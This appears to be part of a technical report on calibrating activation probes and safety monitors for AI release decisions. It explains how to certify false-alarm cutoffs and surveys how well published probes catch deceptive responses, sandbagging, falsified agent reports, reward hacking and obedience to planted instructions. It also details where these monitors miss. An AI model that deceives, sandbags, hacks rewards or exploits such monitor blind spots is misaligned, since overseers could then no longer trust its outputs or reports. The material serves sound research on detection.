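They also penalised uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless examples, to discourage isolated spikes. Extending the penalty to harmful examples tended to make the probe worse, because real evidence of harm can be scattered across a conversation. To score new text, they used a moving average with α = 0.1, which gives earlier scores much more weight than α = 0.5 does. Larger values of α gave worse results.

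On biological misuse, the method raised the detection rate at 1% false alarms by 35.55% relative to a strong earlier probe. For example, if the earlier probe had detected 50% of harmful exchanges, the new one would detect about 68%. The AUROC, already 97.4%, rose by less than one percentage point, so most of the benefit is at strict cutoffs. The best K was 8, since the probe was too sensitive to isolated passages with K = 4 and included windows with little relevant evidence with K = 16.

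The top-K rule requires less separate evidence than it seems to, because the top windows overlap. A single extreme token raises the average of all 16 windows that contain it, and the eight highest windows may all include that token. The penalty on uneven scores may therefore be important. Adding it improved results on all three language models tested, though by less than switching to the top-K rule did.

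The new method's advantage also depended on the data. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets, where texts average about 300 tokens instead of 3,000, it had no clear lead. Google DeepMind's rolling-window rule was even less consistent. To compare the two, He and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve for false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to strict cutoffs. With Llama 3.1, the rolling-window rule scored 93% on one biological test set and 20% on another, while the new method scored 96% and 68%. With Gemma 2, the rolling-window rule scored higher on the first set. A developer should therefore compare rules on data from the planned test instead of adopting the winner of a published comparison.

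### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has to judge a response while the model is still writing it. Its training data have only one label per exchange (a user's prompt with the model's response), which doesn't show where the harmful part begins. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a linear probe on these labels to score every token.

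If every token took the label of its whole exchange, a harmless paragraph that opened both a harmful exchange and a harmless one would get contradictory labels. Training would then push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 0.5.

Two changes to the training address this. The probe's score at each position is now the average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

One spurious token then has much less effect. The training loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct label, is also a weighted sum over positions:

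loss = sum over t of rₜ × Lₜ, where rₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / (sum of e^(z̄ₖ) over all positions k)

Lₜ is the ordinary loss at position t. If the averaged scores at three positions are −3, −2 and 3, the last position gets 99% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, scoring the first two positions as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. When the exchange is harmless, nearly all the loss comes from the confident false alarm at the last position, which is appropriate because a single flag is enough to stop a response. The weights apply to the loss at each position, so the probe still produces a separate score for every token.

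Each change improved the probe, and combining them worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it requires storing only one number. The researchers did not try training with the moving average.

For their main comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set each cutoff at the score that flagged 0.1% of the public WildChat conversations. This method requires no labels, but it works as a limit on false alarms only if nearly all the conversations are harmless. This method would fail badly on a release test designed to provoke violations. If 5% of the test responses were violations, a cutoff that flagged 0.1% of all responses could detect at most 2% of the violations.

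In the final two-stage system, the verdict on a suspicious exchange depends on a weighted average of scores from the probe and a language-model classifier, with 55% of the weight on the probe. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The original Constitutional Classifiers had refused 0.38%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change as an 87% drop.

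That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new design. The researchers' own version of the earlier system refused 0.073% of production queries, so the new design's 0.05% is only about a third lower. Two intermediate versions without the probe refused even fewer, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they were more expensive to run and testers found weaknesses in them at a higher rate. The 0.05% is also the result for both stages together, so a release gate that uses the probe alone shouldn't be expected to match it.

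In tests on recorded attacks, the researchers judged harmfulness over the whole response but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed. At a release gate, the same method would count accidental flags as successes for the probe.

### How to choose the unit and the rule

The cutoff should apply to as much of the transcript as a reviewer needs to read to decide whether a flag is correct. If an agent falsifies a test result in its final report, the reviewer has to compare the report with what the agent did earlier, so the cutoff should apply to the whole task. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, the reviewer usually needs only the response and the user's request.

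The rule for turning token scores into a single score should match how long the behaviour lasts. A false claim in a report may take up only one or two sentences, so a reasonable starting point is to average the scores over a rolling window of 20 to 40 tokens. The highest average anywhere in the task becomes the task's score, and the reviewer can start reading at that window. The mean over a whole response is better for behaviour that runs throughout it, such as persistent flattery. The last token's score can work for a property of the finished answer if the developer trained the probe at that position. For a weak signal that persists across many steps, a cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small excesses over time, may do better than any of these.

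If nobody knows how long the behaviour lasts, the developer can use two rules and flag a task when either score is too high. If each rule has a false alarm rate of at most 2.5%, the combined rate is at most 5%, however the two rules depend on each other.

The developer should then run the complete procedure on harmless tasks and use the resulting task scores to set the cutoff. These tasks need to be as long as those in the release test, because a cutoff based on short tasks can fail on long ones, as it did for several of Google DeepMind's probes. The mix of lengths also matters, because longer tasks have more chances to trigger a false alarm. Suppose half the tasks have ten responses and half have 100, and each response has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. About 1% of the short tasks and nearly 10% of the long ones would then have a false alarm, for an average of about 5%.

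Separate cutoffs for short and long tasks would even out these rates. But the cutoff for long tasks would be higher, so the same violation could be flagged in a short task and missed in a long one. If violations are more likely or more serious in long tasks, the developer should keep the lower cutoff for those tasks and plan for reviewers to read the extra flags.

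## How much data does it take to certify a cutoff?

A developer needs at least 299 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that a cutoff flags no more than 1% of tasks like them. With fewer tasks, even a cutoff at the highest score in the sample may be too low. Detection rates are usually even less certain, because developers have far fewer violations to test on.

### Why a percentile from a small sample is unreliable

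Suppose a developer wants a false alarm rate of 1% and runs a probe on 100 harmless tasks. Setting the cutoff at the second-highest score leaves one task in 100 above it, but there is a 74% chance that this cutoff would flag more than 1% of harmless tasks in the long run. Raising it to the highest score reduces that chance to 37%, with a 13% chance that the long-run rate is above 2%. The developer can't locate the top 1% of harmless scores precisely because a sample of 100 contains only about one task from that range, and often none.

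With more data the true rate usually ends up closer to the target, but it still exceeds the target about half the time. The cutoff in the third section, set at the eleventh-highest of 1,000 harmless scores to meet a 1% budget, has a 58% chance of exceeding that budget, though only about a 1% chance of reaching twice the budget. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose a cutoff on each so that at most 5% of the harmless examples scored above it. The true rate was over 5% for about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several subsets of the data, did no better.

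### The smallest sample that can certify a cutoff

Let α be the highest acceptable false alarm rate and m the number of harmless calibration tasks. Somewhere there is an ideal cutoff that exactly a share α of all harmless tasks would exceed, but the developer doesn't know where it is. The highest calibration score falls below the ideal cutoff only if all m tasks do. Each task has a probability of 1 − α of doing so, so if the tasks are independent, the probability that all of them do is

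(1 − α)^m

This is the risk that a cutoff at the highest score is too low. To keep the risk at or below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Harmless units needed, 95% confidence | Harmless units needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Certifying a cutoff at 95% confidence takes roughly 3/α scores. This number doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. Gao points out that the formula still holds when some scores are tied, as long as the developer flags only scores strictly above the cutoff.

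The minimum sample gives a stricter cutoff than the limit requires. On average, only one harmless task in 300 exceeds the highest of 299 scores, so the developer loses detections that a 1% limit would have allowed. With more data, the developer can use a lower-ranked score. The r-th highest score is too low only if fewer than r of the m tasks exceed the ideal cutoff, so it is acceptable when

sum from i = 0 to r − 1 of (m choose i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(m − i) ≤ δ

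For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, this gives:

| Harmless tasks | Cutoff | Average true false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.84% |

The guarantee holds only if the developer finalizes the probe and the aggregation rule before looking at the calibration scores. Distribution shift can also invalidate it.

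### What to do when there is too little data

If the sample is smaller than the minimum, the developer should report that no cutoff can be certified at the chosen limit. Gao did this in an audit that had only 23 harmless units. A monitor without a cutoff never raises an alarm, so reporting only its 0% false alarm rate would make it look excellent.

With 40 harmless tasks, the developer can still use the highest score as the cutoff and certify a limit of 7.2% at 95% confidence, or 5% at 87% confidence. Either may be good enough, but the developer should decide that before seeing the new model's results. If neither is good enough, the remaining choices are to collect more harmless tasks or to have reviewers read every response.

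### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new score is compared with a set of harmless scores. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score n harmless calibration tasks.
2. Score the new task and count the calibration tasks that score at least as high.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is the p-value.
4. Flag the task if its p-value is at or below the limit α.

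Suppose nine harmless tasks have scores of 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

| New task's score | Calibration tasks at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

With a limit of 10%, the developer would flag only the first task. If a new task is harmless and comes from the same source as the other nine, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has a one-in-ten chance of coming first and causing a false alarm. The p-value is not the probability that a task is harmless, because the calculation uses neither the base rate nor any violations.

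With n harmless tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs only 99 tasks, compared with 299 in the earlier table, because the guarantee is weaker. With 99 tasks, the false alarm rate is 1% on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but 37% of those sets would give a higher rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an average over many researchers with different data is of little help to one who has an "unlucky" calibration set.

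Here is how three rules compare for a 1% limit and 1,000 harmless tasks:

| Rule | Cutoff | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave 1% of the sample above the cutoff | 11th-highest score | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal p-value of at most 0.01 | 10th-highest score | 1.0% | 46% |
| 95% confidence | 5th-highest score | 0.5% | 3% |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. In its example, the target error rate is 10% and the actual rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. With a 1% target, the same number of examples gives an actual rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.7%, a much wider range relative to the target. Matching the relative precision of the 10% case would take about 10,000 examples.

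An unlucky calibration set also affects every task in a test run at once. Bates and colleagues show that this increases false alarms in Fisher's method, a standard way of combining many p-values into one test. If a run has three times as many test tasks as calibration tasks, a combined test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time. They provide a correction, along with adjusted p-values with a high-confidence guarantee.

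Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both the average and the high-confidence guarantee on monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. When the monitors looked for errors in mathematical solutions, they detected more under the average guarantee, as expected, and false alarms stayed within the limits under both. Detection also depended heavily on the quality of the score. It was close to 100% on one set of harmful texts, where the scoring model had been trained for the task, but below 80% on another, where it had not.

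The high-confidence guarantee is better for a release rule that counts unread flags, because the developer has only one calibration set. If reviewers read every flag, the average guarantee should be enough.

### Neyman–Pearson classification and Learn then Test

Tong and colleagues turned the high-confidence bound into a procedure that works with any classifier that returns a score. The developer splits the harmless examples in half, trains the classifier on one half together with the violations, and scores the other half. The cutoff is the lowest of those scores that satisfies the formula for the r-th highest score. In the simulation described earlier, this kept the true false alarm rate below 5% at least 95% of the time. The procedure says nothing about how many violations the classifier will catch. (The paper also gives minimum sample sizes for two other settings but swaps them. A 10%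 limit at 95% confidence needs 29 examples, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence needs 45.)

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles several error rates at once, including ones that can both rise and fall as the cutoff increases, such as the share of flags that are wrong. For each candidate cutoff, the developer tests the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit, and keeps the cutoff if they can reject that hypothesis. Testing more candidates raises the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and a 1% limit, a cutoff with no false alarms then needs 757 harmless tasks instead of 299. The developer can avoid this correction by testing cutoffs in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first failure. A developer could use *Learn then Test* to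 look for a cutoff that keeps false alarms under 1% and misses under 20%. If no cutoff passes both tests, the procedure returns none.

### ConformalGuard

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested conformal p-values on email filtering in *ConformalGuard*. They compared three classifiers that scored each email from 0 to 1. They trained one, a small language model called BERT, on the task, and prompted two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, to return the probability that an email was phishing. They calculated the p-values from 2,000 legitimate emails and tested the result on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones, mostly spam, with a 1% limit on false alarms.

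For comparison, they also set cutoffs on a separate validation set in three ordinary ways: using raw scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The table shows the raw-score cutoff next to the conformal one.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | False alarms, raw cutoff | Detection, raw cutoff | False alarms, conformal | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
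| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

For Claude and GPT-4o, temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the raw scores. Both methods keep the scores in order, apart from ties that isotonic regression creates, and neither can separate emails that share a score. Ten distinct scores allow only about ten different cutoffs, and recalibration can't add more.

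This also explains the loss of detection. One available cutoff for GPT-4o wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails, and the next one down wrongly flagged 1.5%. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the researchers therefore had to use the stricter cutoff, which lowered detection by 32 percentage points. For Claude, detection fell by about six points. Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for filtering at this limit.

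The ordinary methods could probably do better than this comparison suggests. Claude's false alarm rate of 4% is too far above the 1% target to be due to chance, given 1,705 legitimate validation emails. Ties are a likely cause. If the 99th percentile falls within a large group of emails with the same score, a rule that flags scores at or above the cutoff will flag the whole group. A developer could avoid that by flagging only scores strictly above the cutoff. The conformal guarantee also holds only on average. With 2,000 emails, it allows a cutoff at the 20th-highest score, whereas 95% confidence of meeting the 1% target would require the 13th-highest.

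Finer scores improved detection. Averaging three GPT-4o runs, with some randomness in each, raised the number of distinct scores to 105 and detection to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw. That would be awkward at a release gate, because a second run on the same responses could give a different verdict.

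The two language models in this test are old. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4 as retired on June 15, 2026, and the detection rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. But other models also give coarse scores. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), six models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and three numbers made up more than 78% of each model's answers. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that the median model stated a confidence of at least 90 on 91% of the questions in one test set. Both studies asked about confidence in the model's own answers, but a developer who asks a language model for a suspicion score should expect similar clustering.

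*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) recommends counting a score's distinct values before relying on it, since V distinct values allow at most V useful cutoffs. A developer who can see the model's next-token probabilities can do better by weighting each number the model might have stated by its probability. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), this turned a score with eight values into a continuous one. Activation probes rarely have this problem, because a weighted sum of thousands of activation entries can take almost any value.

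### How uncertain is the detection rate?

A certified cutoff says nothing about misses, and a developer may have only 20 confirmed violations on which to measure them.

Suppose a probe catches 18 of 20 violations. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every detection rate that is reasonably compatible with that result. Its lower end is the rate at which catching 18 or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

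P(18 or more of 20) = 0.025 gives a detection rate of 68.3%

Its upper end is the rate at which catching 18 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time:

P(18 or fewer of 20) = 0.025 gives a detection rate of 98.8%

The observed detection rate is 90%, but the probe may miss anywhere from hardly any violations to almost a third of them, an interval about 30 percentage points wide. If the probe flags 10 of 1,000 harmless tasks, the exact interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, which is less than 1.5 points wide.

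The common shortcut of taking the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors fails on samples this small. For 18 out of 20 it gives a range of 77% to 103%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that even with 100 examples, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives 69.9% to 97.2% for 18 out of 20, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For a release gate, though, a wider interval is usually safer.

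The minimum sample sizes in the first table also apply to misses. To be 95% confident that a probe misses no more than 10% of violations, a developer must test it on at least 29 violations, and it must catch all of them. If it misses one, the developer needs at least 46, and if it misses two, at least 61.

Tong and colleagues had this kind of shortage in their data on state-led mass killings, where missing a coming episode is the worse error. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded a mass killing. They suggested that an analyst who used the best of three classifiers and wanted false alarms on at most 40% of the other records should accept a limit of about 20% on missed episodes, which held with only 90% confidence.

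Developers can produce more violations by instructing or training a model to misbehave. This narrows the interval, but the estimated detection rate is then for staged violations, which may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

### Why near-duplicate prompts don't count as independent

All of these calculations assume independent units, but results for paraphrases of the same prompt tend to agree, just as alarms within a task do. Suppose a developer writes 30 prompts and makes ten paraphrases of each, for a total of 300. If all 300 were independent, the developer could certify a 1% limit. In the extreme case, where all ten versions of a prompt always get the same result, each set of ten counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. The developer then has 30 independent units and can certify a limit no lower than 9.5%.

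Most cases fall between these extremes. The design effect measures how much information the repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the actual number of prompts. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was 0.171 and the design effect was 5.15, so the responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones and the published error bars were about 2.3 times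 too narrow.

Sampling several responses to one prompt causes the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 test prompts. The exact interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. The interval therefore describes how often a prompt leads to at least one harmful response in five tries, and the rate per response is unknown.

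The effective sample size is useful for planning, but Kaur warns against putting it into the exact binomial formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. Bowyer and colleagues report that the usual correction for clustered data gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few families.

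The simplest solution is to count each family as one unit when setting the cutoff. The developer can take either the score of one randomly chosen prompt or the highest score from each family, then apply the order-statistic formula to those scores. Using the highest score limits the chance of a false alarm anywhere in a family, so it gives a stricter cutoff. Either way, certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 299 families, however many paraphrases each one contains.

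## How much do current probes catch at strict cutoffs?

In published tests, probes with strict cutoffs catch between 0% and 99% of violations, even when their AUROC is above 0.9. Much of this variation comes from which harmless responses researchers use to set the cutoff. A deception probe can separate deceptive responses from everyday chat almost perfectly, but do much worse at separating them from honest answers to questions that tempt a model to lie. The second comparison is closer to a release test for deception, which consists of such questions.

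### Apollo Research's deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research tested whether a linear probe could detect a model's attempts to mislead someone in pursuit of a goal. They used Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B and trained their main probe on simple true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. Each statement followed an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so that what remained could still have ended in a truth or a lie. The model did not write any of these statements, and none of them is deceptive.

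The probe scores each token at layer 22 of 80, and a response's score is the mean. The researchers tested it on responses that Llama did write:

| Test | What the model does | Honest responses | Deceptive responses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | Plays a person with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading report | Reports an illegal trade to its manager | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
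| Insider trading confirmation | Answers the manager's follow-up question about the trade | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Follows instructions to fail certain questions on purpose | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

Each AUROC compares deceptive and honest responses from the same test, but the researchers set the cutoff using Llama's answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. They chose the score that 1% of those answers exceeded. At that cutoff, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

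Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still concluded that "current performance is insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The lies in their tests were blatant, and the model often stated its plan to deceive in its written reasoning. GPT-4o did about as well as the probe by reading the transcripts. Detection also depended heavily on small choices. For example, moving the probe two layers later cut detection to nearly zero on both insider trading tests, although the probe still separated honest from deceptive responses reasonably well.

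### Why harmless chat is an easy comparison

Everyday chat differs from a lie about insider trading in its subject as well as its honesty, so a probe can separate the two by subject alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues saw signs of this when honest responses in their tests scored much higher than the Alpaca answers, often high enough to be flagged.

Suppose a probe adds 2 points when a conversation involves a temptation to deceive and 1 point when the response is deceptive.

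| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0 |
| Honest response to a tempting question | 2 |
| Deceptive response to a tempting question | 3 |

A cutoff of 1 catches every lie and raises no false alarms on chat, but it also flags every honest response in the test. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it is 1 whether the lies are compared with chat or with the honest responses. A cutoff of 2.5 would fix the problem, but a developer would find that cutoff only by looking at honest responses to tempting questions.

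A false alarm rate measured on chat is relevant to a runtime filter, because most of the traffic the filter sees is ordinary. For a release gate, the developer should set the cutoff using honest responses to the same kind of task as the test.

Training data also affects performance. The researchers trained a second probe on the roleplaying scenarios, in all of which lying would help the character. It was slightly better than the first at telling honest insider trading reports from deceptive ones, but much worse at telling deceptive responses from chat. The researchers suggest that this training made the probe's scores depend less on subject matter.

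The reported detection rates also depended on a mismatch between the paper's method and its released code. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the code set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the Alpaca answers, but then applied it to each response's mean score. When they set the cutoff on response means instead, detection on the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%, while the AUROC did not change. The drop means the corrected cutoff was higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca answers.

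### Harder tests of deception probes

Lies that a model tells on instruction may be easier to detect than lies it learned to tell in training. To test both kinds, Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 models to lie about trivia and fine-tuned two Qwen models to produce 13 versions, each with a hidden behaviour that it denies. One version assumes that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms when translating into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender.

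The comparison covered three detectors, each with a cutoff that flagged 1% of Alpaca answers. The first was an Apollo-style probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads the activation at the model's yes or no after the model is asked whether it just lied. The third uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, classifying the model by how likely each answer was, without reading activations. The table gives medians for the Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest responses that pass, so guessing scores 0.5.

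| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

On trained lies, the two probes had the same AUROC, but the Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy at its cutoff was 0.52, barely better than guessing. If its false alarm rate was still 1%, it caught about 5% of the lies.

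The Apollo-style probe still scored 0.5 when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, made the model keep the same secret about the user's gender, so it seems not to work on this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened it.

A language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which gave that method an advantage. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other audit tools.

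*AgentDecept* tested probes on longer tasks, which averaged 16 turns. The falsification probe described in the first section caught 18.9% of falsified task records with false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, but there were only 37 such records, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 35%. It caught all 37 with false alarms on 5% of neutral turns, but that setting would flag 56% of harmless 16-turn tasks if turns were independent. A combined detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943. It caught 18%, 36% and 74% of deceptive records with false alarms on 1%, 2% and 5% of neutral turns, respectively.

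The researchers applied those probes to GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as it processed transcripts from Google's Gemini models, which had written the reports. The results therefore show how well a probe can detect falsification from the activations of a model reading about it. A model's own activations while it falsifies a report might contain more information or less.

### An audit with cutoffs fixed in advance

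Gao tested monitors on four benchmarks, none of which is about deception. The first contains the high-stakes conversations that McKenzie and colleagues collected. In the second, monitors predict, before the small model Llama 3.2 3B writes its first token, whether it will refuse a request. In the third, AgentDojo, they predict whether an agent will obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, they predict whether a browser agent will fail at its task.

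Gao compared text-only, activation-only and combined monitors on each benchmark. Gao used separate harmless cases to choose cutoffs that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false alarm rate within 5% or 10%, and fixed those cutoffs before calculating the test results. The actual false alarm rates are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Monitor | AUROC | Detection, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
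| High-stakes conversations | Text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| | Both | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| | Both | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Planted instructions | Text | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| | Activations, last token | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
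| | Both | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| | Activations, mean | 0.922 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| Browser task failures | Activations | 0.874 | no cutoff | no cutoff |

Gao had set 80% detection as the target, and no monitor reached it at either budget.

The 64% detection rate for high-stakes conversations probably understates what that monitor can do. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for choosing the cutoff, so certifying a false alarm rate of at most 5% meant using the highest score among them. The actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%, and with more data Gao could have certified a lower cutoff that caught more. The shortage of data matters less for refusals, which had 372 harmless cases. An uncertified 5% cutoff there raised the activation monitor's detection only from 72% to 75%, so most of the remaining misses are due to the monitor itself.

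The results for planted instructions are the worst. The monitor that averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. Part of this gap arises because the AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while Gao counted alarms on cases of ten attempts each. One harmless attempt with a high score was enough for a false alarm, so the cutoff had to be high. In a later check with one attempt per case, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget was 36%, compared with 5% with ten attempts per case, though the 36% is only five of 14 cases.

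The 10% budget also failed on this benchmark, where three monitors exceeded it. The last-token monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, and the other two on 15 each. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only 0.2%. The test used the same model and code but different user tasks, which may have been enough to make the cutoff wrong. At the 5% budget, alarms clustered in tasks involving the workplace chat program Slack. Every correct detection was in these tasks, and the text monitor's false alarm rate on them was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

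The browser tasks have no cutoff because, as the previous section noted, there were only 23 harmless cases.

Combining activations with text improved detection on two benchmarks. With a 5% budget, it raised detection by 26 percentage points on high-stakes conversations (95% interval 15 to 43) and by 11 points on refusals (8 to 14). With a 10% budget, the gains were about 8 and 4 points, and the 8-point gain could be due to chance. Activations added nothing on planted instructions.

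These comparisons depend on how good the text monitor was. For high-stakes conversations, it was a simple classifier based on words. For refusals and planted instructions, it also used forecasts from a language model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A developer deciding on a release can use a much stronger text monitor, which may or may not remove the probes' advantage.

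The audit has other limits. Both agents used a small model, with 7 billion parameters. The audit had only 38 cases of obedience, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set beforehand. Gao had also seen earlier results on the first two benchmarks. Of the 969 refusal test requests, 207 had appeared in the training data, but this made little difference, since the combined monitor still caught 71% and 77% of refusals among the unseen requests. The audit is strong evidence that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, but it covers only four hand-picked cases, so it can't show how often probes fail.

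### Goodfire's reward hacking probes

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, exploited scoring flaws in 50% to 96% of attempts across three benchmarks of agent tasks. Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting models, describes behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution word for word after being told to solve the problem independently.

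Goodfire's researchers found the signal with a difference in means. They took simple artificial code examples, averaged the activations over those with reward hacking and those without, and subtracted:

w = (mean activation with hacking) − (mean activation without hacking)

The product w · h then measures how far a new activation h points in the direction of hacking. Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that language models miss when reading the written reasoning, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. If so, the probes would be worth adding to a gate.

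With hacking this common, even random flags would be right at least half the time, so high precision on these benchmarks is weak evidence that the probe works. Testing a strict cutoff also requires harmless attempts, but if 96% of attempts are hacks, a run of 1,000 contains only about 40 harmless ones, fewer than the 59 needed to certify a 5% false alarm limit with 95% confidence.

To check what the signal means, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One describes computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another describes an image program that hid information it would need later. This is good evidence that the signal is related to gaming a measure. But both texts describe cheating by others, so an agent that points out a loophole and declines to use it might also get a high score. A developer should test the cutoff on harmless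 attempts like these.

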